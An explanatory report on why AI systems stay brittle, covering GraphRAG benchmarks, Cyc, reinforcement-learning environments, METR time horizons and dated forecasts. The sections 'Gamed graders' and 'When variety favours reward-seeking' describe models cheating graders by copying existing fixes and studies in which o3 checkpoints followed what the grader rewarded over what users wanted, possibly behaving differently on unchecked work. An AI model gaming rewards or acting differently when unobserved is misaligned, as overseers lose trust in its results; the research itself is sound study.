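Edge and colleagues compared plain retrieval with several methods that draw on the whole collection. A language model judged the whole-collection answers more comprehensive in 72 to 83 percent of comparisons. But one of these methods used no graph and summarised the original text in batches. GraphRAG's best versions beat it in only 57 percent of comparisons on podcasts and 64 percent on news articles, and the number of factual claims in their answers did not differ significantly. Most of the improvement therefore came from covering all the documents. The graph's main benefit was that answering from its most general summaries took over 97 percent fewer tokens than going through the original text.

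On questions with definite answers, the results depend on the type of question. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, a comparison presented at a conference in August 2026, gave every method the same small language model:

| Method | Single facts | Two-step questions | Questions about time | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 30.7 | 96.0 |
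| Graph relations only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 18.7 | 98.7 |
| GraphRAG, nearby entities | 63.0 | 61.7 | 50.6 | 80.1 |
| GraphRAG, general summaries | 54.5 | 45.2 | 53.3 | 19.3 |
| HippoRAG2, which uses a graph to find passages | 61.0 | 63.0 | 49.9 | 85.7 |

The first two columns show overlap with the correct answer, and the other two show the percentage correct. Plain retrieval was best for single facts, while some graph methods did better when an answer required connecting several documents. Using only the graph's relations worked badly because extraction had left too much out. The graph contained only about 65 percent of the entities that answered the questions.

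The correct response to the unanswerable questions is that the documents don't contain enough information. With plain retrieval, the model nearly always gave this response. With general summaries, which covered the most text, it did so only about one time in five, by far the worst result of any method.

Other comparisons broadly agree. In *When to use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on medical guidelines and old novels, and found plain retrieval better for simple facts and graphs better for complex reasoning and summaries. Using the same benchmark, *LinearRAG* (2025) reports that graph methods retrieved somewhat more of the evidence but also more irrelevant text. The graph methods scored 37 to 55 percent for relevance, compared with 63 percent for plain retrieval. For example, a question about the impacts of climate change might retrieve passages on economic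 policy because a weak link in the graph connects the two.

The early win rates may also have been too high. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) found much more moderate gains with a fairer evaluation method. Han and colleagues found that when a language model judges two summaries, the result can depend heavily on which one comes first.

### Models that run their own searches

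Suppose someone asks where the founder of a certain company was born. The page with the birthplace may not mention the company, so a single search can miss that page. A model that controls its own searches can find the founder's name and then search for that name. It can also reword a failed search, which helps when the source uses a synonym, or check a doubtful claim against another source. By 2026, models working as agents routinely searched this way.

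Han and colleagues tested a simple version in which the model alternates between searching and reasoning. This improved results for most methods, and the gains were larger on multi-step questions than on questions about single facts. Even with repeated searching, graph methods usually kept their lead on multi-step questions. The models in this test date from 2024, and newer agents are probably much better at deciding what to search for next.

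Searching in several steps also adds chances for error. If each of five searches succeeds 90 percent of the time and the model never detects a failure, it completes the chain 59 percent of the time. If it detects half of its failures and retries once, with the same chance of success, that rises to 75 percent. How much an agent gains from extra searches therefore depends on whether it can detect bad results. In Han and colleagues' test, one version of GraphRAG did notably poorly on unanswerable questions when it searched repeatedly, perhaps because each search is another chance to find something that looks like an answer but isn't.

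Questions have become harder too. Weller and colleagues note that BrowseComp, a test for search agents, combines five or more conditions in each question.

### Lenat and Marcus's proposal

Retrieved text gives a model more to read, but the model still has to do the reasoning. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, proposed giving part of that job to Cyc or a similar system. One of their complaints was that ChatGPT told them Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies in it. They suggested five ways to combine the two kinds of system:

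- Cyc checks the language model's statements and rejects false ones.
- Cyc generates millions or billions of common-sense statements as training text. This would counter reporting bias, since hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe.
- The language model translates English into Cyc's logical language, and Cyc corrects the result and stores it.
- Cyc draws new conclusions from a conversation and passes them to the language model.
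- Cyc supplies the chain of reasoning behind an answer, with a source for each step.

Cyc's logic can record that all Swedes have the same king but not the same mother. A graph that only links "Swede" to "king" and "Swede" to "mother" loses this difference.

The obvious objection is that Cyc took 2,000 person-years of work. Lenat and Marcus report that experiments with larger teams generally reduced total output, so hiring more people would not have been an easy way to finish sooner. Cyc also grew from two dozen specialised reasoning methods in 1989 to over 1,100, and new applications sometimes required another, such as one for balancing chemical equations. Its general-purpose prover was supposed to handle whatever the others couldn't, but it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. The team switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit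 faster.

Lenat and Marcus hoped that language models would do much of the writing. They had GPT-3 translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation left out "you" and made the date the subject of "touched". They thought this might be close enough for Cyc to repair. Models have improved greatly since then, so translation is probably no longer the main obstacle. But someone or something still has to decide whether each statement is generally true, and where it applies. Cyc can flag a new statement that contradicts what it already contains, but it can't detect a false one on a subject it doesn't cover.

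Lenat led Cycorp, so he had a stake in the proposal. Other researchers also could not easily build on Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) takes up Lenat and Marcus's list of 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, but describes Cyc as proprietary and complex and turns to a different kind of common-sense reasoner. That reasoner still needs explicit knowledge, which leaves open who will write its rules.

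GraphRAG avoids most of that work because a language model writes the entries and nobody checks them one by one. But it has no rules for deriving new facts and no defaults that a later exception can override. If one document reports a merger and another reports that it fell through, both can end up in the graph, and the language model has to work out which still holds.

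## 2024 to 2026: building reinforcement-learning environments for missing skills

A model that has fetched a shop's refund policy can still apply it to the wrong order. Developers have tried to fix such mistakes by having models practise. In 2024 OpenAI trained o1 on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and developers have since trained models on a growing range of scored tasks. Many of these tasks take place in reinforcement-learning environments, such as a copy of a travel website, a spreadsheet program or a simulated company.

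The coverage argument applies here with practice tasks in place of facts. If a model fails at filing expense reports, someone builds an environment where it can practice filing them. The effect on brittleness depends on whether the model also gets better at work that nobody built an environment for.

### What an environment contains

Surge AI, a company that sells training data, built an environment called CoreCraft. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, describe it as a simulated online shop for computer parts, where the model works in customer support. It has these parts:

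- The starting state is a set of over 2,500 records, including customers, orders, products and company policies.
- The tools are 23 functions that the model can call, for example to search the orders or process a return.
- A task is an instruction, such as finding every order for a certain product in November.
- The grader is a language model that checks the final answer against criteria that experts wrote. One criterion is that the answer should identify a power supply as too weak for the graphics card.

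GPT-5.2 failed the November task. The search tool returns at most ten results at a time, and it returned exactly ten, going back only to 18 November. A human clerk would have suspected there were more. GPT-5.2 treated the ten as the full list, and a manager who read its answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

In other environments, the grader is an ordinary program. It runs the project's tests if the task is to fix a bug, or checks the model's final answer if the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb. Barber and Denain give these examples in a January 2026 article for the research group Epoch AI. The article draws on interviews with 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. One copied application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one task.

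### One round of training

A round of training on one task goes like this:

1. The training program starts several copies of the environment in the same state and gives the model the same task in each. Mehta and colleagues used 16 copies.
2. The model works in each copy until it gives a final answer. The attempts differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random.
3. The grader scores each attempt.
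4. The training program compares each score with the group's average.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Step 4 commonly uses the group-relative advantage. For an attempt with score rᵢ, this is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If three of the four had succeeded, each success would have had only 0.58. A success therefore counts for more when it is rare.

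Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACE* that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. A pointless search in a successful attempt therefore becomes more likely too. This should mostly even out over many attempts, because pointless searches also occur in failed ones.

If all the attempts at a task get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. At a 2 percent pass rate, a group of 16 attempts has a 28 percent chance of including at least one success, and a group of 64 has a 73 percent chance. When the pass rate reaches about 70 percent, developers may replace the task with a harder one.

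This limits what an environment can add. This kind of training only strengthens what the model already does sometimes, whereas someone can enter a fact into Cyc that is unrelated to the rest of its knowledge. To teach a skill the model never shows, builders need easier tasks that lead up to it or worked examples for the model to imitate.

### Who builds environments, and what they cost

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 new companies selling environments. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and concentrated on one to three customers. Older data companies such as Surge and Mercor sell environments too, and can quickly find doctors, lawyers or accountants to write tasks and grading criteria. AI developers also build their own.

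Mathematics and coding came first, and coding is still in the greatest demand. The main growth is in office work, such as filing expenses, updating customer records and making slides from a brief. Barber and Denain's interviewees also expected longer tasks that involve several programs. The two articles give these costs:

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
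| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing power used to train on one task | $2,400 |

The last figure is an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments for software engineering. It suggests that buying cheap tasks does not save money, because a bad task wastes computing power that costs more than the task did.

One task costs 30 to 300 times as much as one of Cyc's assertions, which cost about $6.70 each. This comparison makes environments look too expensive if a model learns more than a single fact from each task. Total spending may also be large. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, about five times what Cyc cost in four decades. $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each.

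Some coding tasks are much cheaper to make because programmers have already done most of the work. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection drawn from 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to public software projects. It includes a change only if the change made failing tests pass without breaking any others and met several further conditions. That left 21,336 tasks, under 5 percent of the total. Other programs create tasks by planting bugs in working code.

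Both methods need a definitive test of whether the job is done. No such test exists for a good client presentation, so experts have to write the criteria one task at a time. Coverage therefore grows fastest where answers are easy to check, which may have little relation to where models fail most.

More spending doesn't automatically produce more useful coverage either. A researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful, and the founder of a company that builds environments said the "number one bottleneck" was maintaining quality while expanding.

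### CoreCraft's results on outside tests

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 1,000 CoreCraft tasks in a single pass. On 150 other tasks, the model's pass rate rose from 25.37 to 36.76 percent, or about 17 more tasks. That put it above Claude Opus 4.5 (33.49 percent) and just below GPT-5.1 (36.86 percent). But the 150 tasks were a random sample from the same shop as the training tasks, with the same tools and records.

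Four outside tests give better evidence on brittleness:

| Test | Content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | Calling one function correctly | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel | Calling several functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service for a different shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The gain on τ²-Bench Retail is the least surprising, since its tasks are so similar to selling computer parts. The gain on Toolathlon is the hardest to attribute to such similarity, because its 108 tasks include unrelated work such as grading coursework and managing servers.

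The model attempted each Toolathlon task three times. After training, the number of tasks it solved at least once rose from 32 to 38, and the number it solved every time rose from 10 to 19. So a good part of the improvement was in reliability on tasks it could already solve sometimes, as one would expect from the training method. Greater reliability is valuable because an assistant that fails unpredictably is hard to use, but it is weaker evidence that the model can now handle kinds of work it previously could not. The trained model still passed only 13 percent of attempts at monitoring and operations tasks.

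Surge AI ran this study on its own product, so it had an interest in finding that the skills transfer. It trained only one model. Mehta and colleagues credit the realistic workflows and expert criteria for the transfer, but they did not compare CoreCraft with a cheaper or less realistic environment, so 1,000 tasks in a crude simulated shop might have worked just as well.

### Does variety help?

In *SCALER*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of variety by changing the number of environments. They turned programming-contest problems into 2,739 environments, each able to generate any number of puzzles. In one, the model gets a list of numbers, may reverse the signs of a stretch at the start and a stretch at the end, and has to find the largest total it can reach. Longer lists make the puzzle harder.

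After each step, the difficulty d of an environment changes according to

new d = d + β × (accuracy − target)

within fixed limits, where β sets the speed of adjustment. If the model succeeds more often than the target, the puzzles get harder. This keeps most of them in the range where some attempts succeed and others fail.

Xu and colleagues trained small models with 8, 64, 512 or 2,739 environments, then tested them on five outside benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Average accuracy rose with the number of environments. The training budget was the same each time, so models trained with more environments had less practice in each one. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that variety itself helps.

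The benefit was modest, though. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 35.9 percent before training, 52.0 percent after training on a fixed set of 7,500 mathematics problems, and 54.3 percent after training on all the SCALER environments. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, and replacing the fixed problems with SCALER added about two points. For a smaller model, SCALER's advantage over the better of two fixed sets was only about one point.

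SCALER also shows how an environment can neglect the other half of McCarthy's complaint about expert systems, that they don't recognise their own limitations. Its instructions for generating puzzles favour cases that have a solution, which stops a model from scoring well by always answering that none exists. Environment builders in general also avoid tasks with a pass rate of zero, partly because these may be impossible. But a model that practises almost entirely on solvable tasks gets little practice at noticing an unsolvable one. This might help to explain why AI agents often keep working when a task rests on an invalid premise.

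### Four missing skills

Kang and colleagues took a more targeted approach. Their system, TRACE, works like this:

1. A model attempts the tasks in a benchmark.
2. A second model compares the successes with the failures and lists skills that are missing much more often in the failures.
3. For each missing skill, a model writes an environment that rewards using it.
4. The training program trains a separate adapter, a small set of additional parameters, in each environment.
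5. When a new task arrives, the original model chooses which adapter to use, if any.

On τ²-Bench, with its airline and retail tasks, TRACE found four main gaps: reasoning about structured data, finishing tasks with several steps, checking that an action is allowed before taking it, and calling tools precisely. Kang and colleagues compared several ways of training the same model:

| Training | Pass rate |
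|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| Practice in the benchmark's own environment | 37.8% |
| Broad set of artificial environments | 38.4% |
| One missing skill | 40.3% |
| Four missing skills, one shared adapter | 40.9% |
| Four missing skills, a separate adapter for each | 47.0% |

The shared adapter solved only one more of the benchmark's 164 tasks than an adapter for a single skill. The skills did not combine well in one set of parameters, at least in a model of this size with this much training. Keeping them separate worked better, much as Cyc's builders kept contradictory assertions in separate microtheories.

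But TRACE had an advantage over the broad environments because it chose its skills by studying failures on the same benchmark that Kang and colleagues then used to compare the methods. The comparison shows that diagnosis is an efficient way to repair known failures, but it provides little evidence about unseen failures, which the broad environments are supposed to prevent.

The broad environments raised the pass rate by 5.5 points on a benchmark they were not designed for. Kang and colleagues used them as a baseline they hoped to outperform, so this is more independent evidence of transfer than Surge AI's own results. On a second benchmark, the broad environments raised the average partial-credit score from 0.41 to 0.50, but the number of perfectly solved tasks rose only from 19 to 20 out of 129.

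### New tasks and new rules

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "environment scaling" conflates three things: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, writing more tasks under the same rules, and building environments with different rules. The rules determine which actions are possible, what each one does, what the model observes and what feedback it receives.

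In CoreCraft, asking about a refund instead of a delivery changes only the task. The rules would change if every return needed a manager's approval, or if the search tool worked differently. A model that has learned a fixed sequence of steps could handle the new request but fail under the new rules.

Zhang and colleagues measure the difference between environments E and E′ by what a model could observe:

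d(E, E′) = max over π of D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′))

- π is a way of acting, such as searching first and then asking the customer.
- z is the record of actions, observations and feedback over a set number of steps.
- P(z | π, E) is the probability of that record if the model acts in way π in environment E.
- D measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

If no way of acting reveals a difference, d is zero and the two count as the same environment, however different their code is.

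By this standard, CoreCraft's 1,000 training tasks all come from one environment, and Toolathlon tests the model under different rules. SCALER is harder to classify because its puzzles vary a great deal, but the model interacts with all of them in nearly the same way, by reading a problem and returning an answer.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding tasks under fixed rules leaves models brittle when the rules change, though they accept that more tasks may be enough for a model that will always work under the same rules. Theirs is a position paper with no training results. CoreCraft is a partial counterexample, because practice in one shop helped with unfamiliar tools.

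### One skill at a time, or skill in general

On one view, reinforcement learning has to add skills one at a time, so models will stay excellent at what they have practised and much weaker elsewhere. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued along these lines in essays he wrote before moving to shorter timelines in November 2026. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours. He suggested that a student who practised for only 100 hours and still did well would probably have the better career.

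According to this view, pretraining gives a model moderate ability across nearly everything people write about, and reinforcement learning raises particular skills far above that level. A model can adapt to a new situation using what is in its prompt, but only at the lower level. Developers therefore have to find each gap and change the training to fill it.

Outside its practised skills, such a model is more like Lenat and Feigenbaum's engineer, who can fall back on general knowledge, than like an expert system, which fails abruptly beyond its specialty. How brittle the model is depends on how good its general knowledge is, and better pretraining improves that knowledge without anyone having to list the gaps.

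Mechanize has argued the opposite, that enough variety will produce general skill, as it did in pretraining. GPT-3's broad pretraining removed much of the need to train for each language task separately. If reinforcement learning follows the same course, a model that has practised in enough different environments will pick up an unfamiliar job from a short description. Mechanize sells environments, so it would benefit if developers believed this.

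The experiments give some support to both sides. CoreCraft and SCALER improved performance on tasks the models hadn't been trained for, while TRACE did best by treating each skill separately. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities, and a researcher said tasks should draw on common skills. This suggests that the number of environments matters less than how much they share with the work models will later do.

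The disagreement is about how much transfer occurs, since hardly anyone thinks it is zero or complete. A developer could measure transfer by counting how many new training tasks a model needs in each new kind of work before it reaches, say, a 70 percent pass rate. If that number kept falling from one kind of work to the next, the second view would look right. The Cyc team had proposed the same kind of measurement for encyclopedia articles. None of these training studies reports such a count.

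### METR's task lengths

The evaluation group METR measures progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In a November 2026 report on models' ability to do AI research and development, METR gave horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

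An earlier post, *METR Time Horizons*, also put the pace at tenfold a year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending and could no longer grow as quickly. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

This is very fast progress, but the one-skill-at-a-time view also predicts fast progress here. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where developers buy the most environments and have the best automatic graders. Longer horizons in software don't show how quickly models are improving at work that few people have built environments for.

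METR found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. This supports the second view more strongly, because developers can't easily train on such tasks with an automatic grader, though some of the improvement may come from better pretraining rather than transfer between environments. A time horizon is also an average over many tasks, so a model with a 27-hour horizon may still fail at an unusual ten-minute task, and that failure would barely change the figure.

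### Gamed graders

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly, which may not be what the builders wanted. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in an old version of a program. If the environment also contains later versions, the model can copy the fix from them. It then gets full marks without practising how to find a bug, and it will be no better prepared for a program whose bug nobody has fixed.

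Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that the most important quality in an environment is resistance to this kind of cheating. One founder said that achieving this takes "many many iterations", even though models had become less prone to cheating over the previous year. Each repair to a grader closes only the loopholes that someone has found, so graders can have the same long tail of unforeseen cases as the systems they train.

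A model can also learn the wrong thing from a grader that never makes a mistake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the well-known example of a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the program learned to run to the right. Both aims earn the same score until someone moves the coin.

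### When variety favours reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues looked for a more general version of this problem, in which a model tries to do whatever its grader rewards, regardless of the task's purpose. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They used documents written for the experiment to teach each copy that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. When they tested which of the two each copy would follow, copies from later in the run more often did what the grader rewarded.

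vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model with different training, so it doesn't refute the original result. It does suggest that reinforcement learning won't always have this effect.

The variety of the training may matter. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 attempts, split evenly among the environments. The model gets 10,000 attempts at each environment's particular skills if there are 10 environments, but only 100 if there are 1,000. A habit that helps in every environment, such as working out what the grader rewards, can be reinforced on all 100,000 attempts in both cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly suggests that training may favour widely applicable patterns of thought because it reinforces them in more situations.

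*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simplified mathematical model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it starts out very rare. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a more formal account of why traits become more common in training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

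Mechanize's hopes for variety depend on much the same mechanism. Checking whether a search has returned all its results is also useful almost everywhere, so varied training should strengthen that habit too. The theory therefore implies only that variety strengthens general habits, whether good or bad.

Reward-seeking would also be hard to detect with the usual tests for brittleness. A model that tries to satisfy its grader may do very well in environments it has never seen, if their graders are sound, but it might behave quite differently on work it expects nobody to check.

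## Dated forecasts that more knowledge or data would end brittleness, and how they turned out

Whether varied practice will give models general skill is still a matter of forecasting. People have made similar forecasts since Cyc began, often with dates, while others have predicted just as firmly that programs would go on failing. These are some of the best known whose outcomes we can now judge, at least in part:

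| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas Lenat, 1980s | A million hand-written axioms would let Cyc start learning by reading | Mid-1990s | Missed |
| Lenat, 1980s | Machine learning "would probably never scale up" without a project like Cyc | None | Wrong |
| Lenat, 1994 | Cyc would recognise an allusion to Theseus and the Minotaur | 1997 | Unknown |
| Lenat, about 2001 | Cyc would have 100 million assertions | 2007 | Missed by a wide margin |
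| Yann LeCun, 2022 | Text alone would never teach a model that an object moves with the table it rests on | None | Wrong |
| Gary Marcus, 2022 | Pure scaling of language models would eventually start to run out | None | Depends on what "pure" means |
| Sam Altman, June 2023 | Hallucinations would be in "a much, much better place", and "we won't still talk about these" | December 2024 to June 2025 | First part probably right, second part wrong |
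| Mustafa Suleyman, June 2023 | Hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025" | 2025 | Missed, in the ordinary sense of the words |
| Emily Bender, August 2023 | Hallucination "isn't fixable", and the remaining errors would be more obscure | None | First part open, second part right so far |
| Raza Habib, April 2024 | Hallucinations would be solved "within a year" | April 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI would be "smarter than any one human" | Around the end of 2025 | Missed |
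| Marcus, start of 2025 | No artificial general intelligence, and continued hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" | End of 2025 | Right |
| Marcus, start of 2025 | Driverless cars would run in only "a modest number of cities" | End of 2025 | Right |

### The growing estimate of what Cyc needed

Lenat's estimates of how much knowledge would be enough rose by a factor of several hundred in 15 years:

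| Year | Amount | What it was supposed to be enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | At least 250,000 rules | Completing Cyc |
| 1987 | Under 1 million entries | Completing Cyc |
| 1991 | About 10 million facts | Learning more easily by reading than from staff |
| 1994 | 4 million rules | Common sense |
| 1994 | Another 20 to 40 million items | Common knowledge, as in textbooks and newspapers |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions | Knowing as much as a typical person |

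In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), the interviewer asked Lenat why the number of rules had gone from one million to two million and then to four million. Lenat answered, "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are." Early on, the Cyc team had found six possible meanings in the statement that grebes have small wings. Builders can't tell how many entries a sentence needs until they try to encode it.

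The estimates use different units and are for different goals, so part of the rise reflects growing ambition. But the remaining work also grew. In 1987 the team thought it needed fewer than a million entries in total. By 2001 Cyc had about 1.5 million assertions and was 98.5 million short of Lenat's new target.

Cyc had grown by an average of under 90,000 assertions a year since 1984, and reaching 100 million by 2007 would have taken about 16 million a year. Lenat hoped that volunteers on the internet would make up the difference by entering 10 million in 2002 and more each year after that. Open Mind Common Sense, which let volunteers write in plain English, had collected only about 700,000 sentences by 2004. Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut* quotes the writer David Auerbach, who put Cyc at 5 million assertions after more than 25 years.

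In March 2016 Lenat told MIT Technology Review that one reason for commercialising Cyc was "the doneness of Cyc", though he said work remained, mostly in specialities such as finance and oncology. If common sense was nearly complete by then, the estimate of 100 million had been far too high. But the original aim was a program that learned by reading, and people were still supplying the knowledge. The chief executive of Lucid, the company selling Cyc, said its staff interviewed each customer's experts, read the customer's documents and then put what they learned into Cyc.

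Lenat was also wrong about the approaches competing with Cyc. In his 1995 report, he wrote that the team took on Cyc reluctantly, because it was clear that language understanding and machine learning would probably never scale up by themselves. He also suggested that within a decade Cyc could help a word processor detect when an author writes "Later, we will address" something and never addresses it. Language models can now do this, but they learned it from text, not from Cyc.

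### What "largely eliminated" means

Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, made his forecast in a post on X. In *AI gets accurate*, Crovitz recounts that Marcus replied by offering to bet $25,000 against it. Marcus later reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still gets things wrong 20 percent of the time. Marcus is our only source for this definition, and whether the forecast came true depends heavily on it. In spring 2024, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17 percent of Magesh and colleagues' legal questions, meaning that its answer was false or cited the wrong source. That rate met the reported standard a year early, but few lawyers would say the problem had been largely eliminated.

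Suleyman's later statements were less ambitious. At Davos in January 2024, he said he thought of hallucinations "more as creativity" (World Economic Forum, 2024). The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed* reports his view that AI would need two more generations of models, and up to 100 times as much computing power, to act consistently. In December 2025, he told Bloomberg (2025) that Microsoft's agent for tasks such as buying gifts "doesn't always get it right" and was not yet generally available.

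Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience in Delhi that he thought it would take "a year and a half, two years" to improve on hallucinations, according to O'Brien (2023) in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will…*. Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes, had pointed out that a hallucinated ingredient is a serious problem. The models did improve, and Nielsen (2025), in *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, reports that larger models hallucinated less. But in June 2025, as the two years ran out, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* described high-profile mistakes that were still embarrassing users.

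Habib, who ran a company that helped developers build with language models, at least gave a reason for his forecast. Royle (2024), in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*, quotes him as saying that models are well calibrated after pretraining (their confidence matches how often they are right) but that later training on human preferences undoes this. Developers would therefore only have to preserve the calibration the model had already learned.

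This is a good argument that a model could learn when to say "I don't know", but learning that wouldn't give it the missing facts. A perfectly calibrated model with 60 percent confidence in a birthday is still wrong 40 percent of the time if it always answers. Habib also thought the models could be useful even if hallucinations weren't solved, since people were used to checking search results.

Marcus told The Jakarta Post (2025) that Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, had made an even bolder forecast in 2023, offering to bet any amount that hallucinations would be gone in three months. A critic's memory of a conversation two years earlier is too weak as evidence to count the forecast against Hoffman.

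### The object on the table

In 2022, LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, argued that even a vastly larger language model would never learn that pushing a table also moves the things on it. He chose this example because he thought it was too obvious for anyone to have explained in text.

He was nearly right about what people write, as Gordon and Van Durme's work on reporting bias suggests. But a text can imply a fact without stating it. If a waiter carries a tray across a room and a guest takes a glass from it, the glass must have moved with the tray. Learning how trays work can help a model predict the next word in thousands of such stories, and models trained on text soon answered questions like LeCun's correctly.

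LeCun could reply that answering in words is much easier than predicting exactly where the glass will slide, which a robot waiter would need to do. He has also made a broader claim, discussed in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, that language models which write one token at a time are not the way to superhuman intelligence. The failure of the table example weakens one argument for this claim but doesn't refute the claim itself.

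Marcus had made a similar mistake with GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3. He collected simple prompts that it got wrong, including one that begins with someone putting two trophies on a table, and took the errors as evidence that language models lack a robust model of how events unfold. Marcus writes in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that LeCun replied in 2019 that the errors were just about mathematics, which nobody had trained the machines to do.

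For *My Bet*, Scott Alexander gave Marcus's prompts to an advanced version of GPT-3. He also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and concluded that larger models had fixed such mistakes. Marcus still stood by his general claim. He may be right, but his examples turned out to be poor evidence of a lasting limit.

### Marcus's hits and misses

At the start of 2025, Marcus scored his own forecasts in *Review of past predictions*. He counted seven core forecasts for 2024 as "pretty much right on the money", including that no GPT-5 would appear and that hallucinations would have no robust solution. He admitted he had been "flat out wrong" about investors, who were still giving OpenAI money at a valuation of over $150 billion. He gave himself only partial credit for predicting that 2024 would be the year of AI disillusionment, because many people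 were still enthusiastic. Fortune (2024) reported that the economist Daron Acemoglu had gone further and predicted that AI would disappoint everyone in 2024.

Marcus then made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. His high-confidence predictions about reliability held up, but they were fairly safe, because a handful of bad answers is enough to show that hallucinations "continue to haunt" AI. His forecast about driverless cars was more informative, because a rapid expansion could have proved it wrong. Waymo's driverless service had still reached only 14 cities by September 2026.

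He predicted, with low confidence, that 2025 might bring models that were quite good at tasks for which developers could make high-quality synthetic data, but only slightly better than before at other tasks. This is close to the view that reinforcement learning adds skills one at a time, for which the evidence is still mixed.

Marcus's best-known claim is that scaling would run out. In February 2025 he wrote in Fortune that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (Marcus (2025), *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*). If "pure" means more text and larger models and nothing else, he has a reasonable case, because developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning and on reasoning before answering. But anyone who took him to mean that AI was about to stall would have been badly wrong about 2025 and 2026.

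The word "pure" will also matter for Gary Marcus's predictions about 2029. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a prediction-market page, lists the claim that "pure" language models will still hallucinate then, while other designs may do better. If a model stops hallucinating because it checks its answers with a search engine, both sides could say they were right.

### Patel's change of mind

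Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reason was models' progress in mathematics. In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models do best, because researchers can test each idea by checking whether it makes training more efficient, and they don't need an elegant theory.

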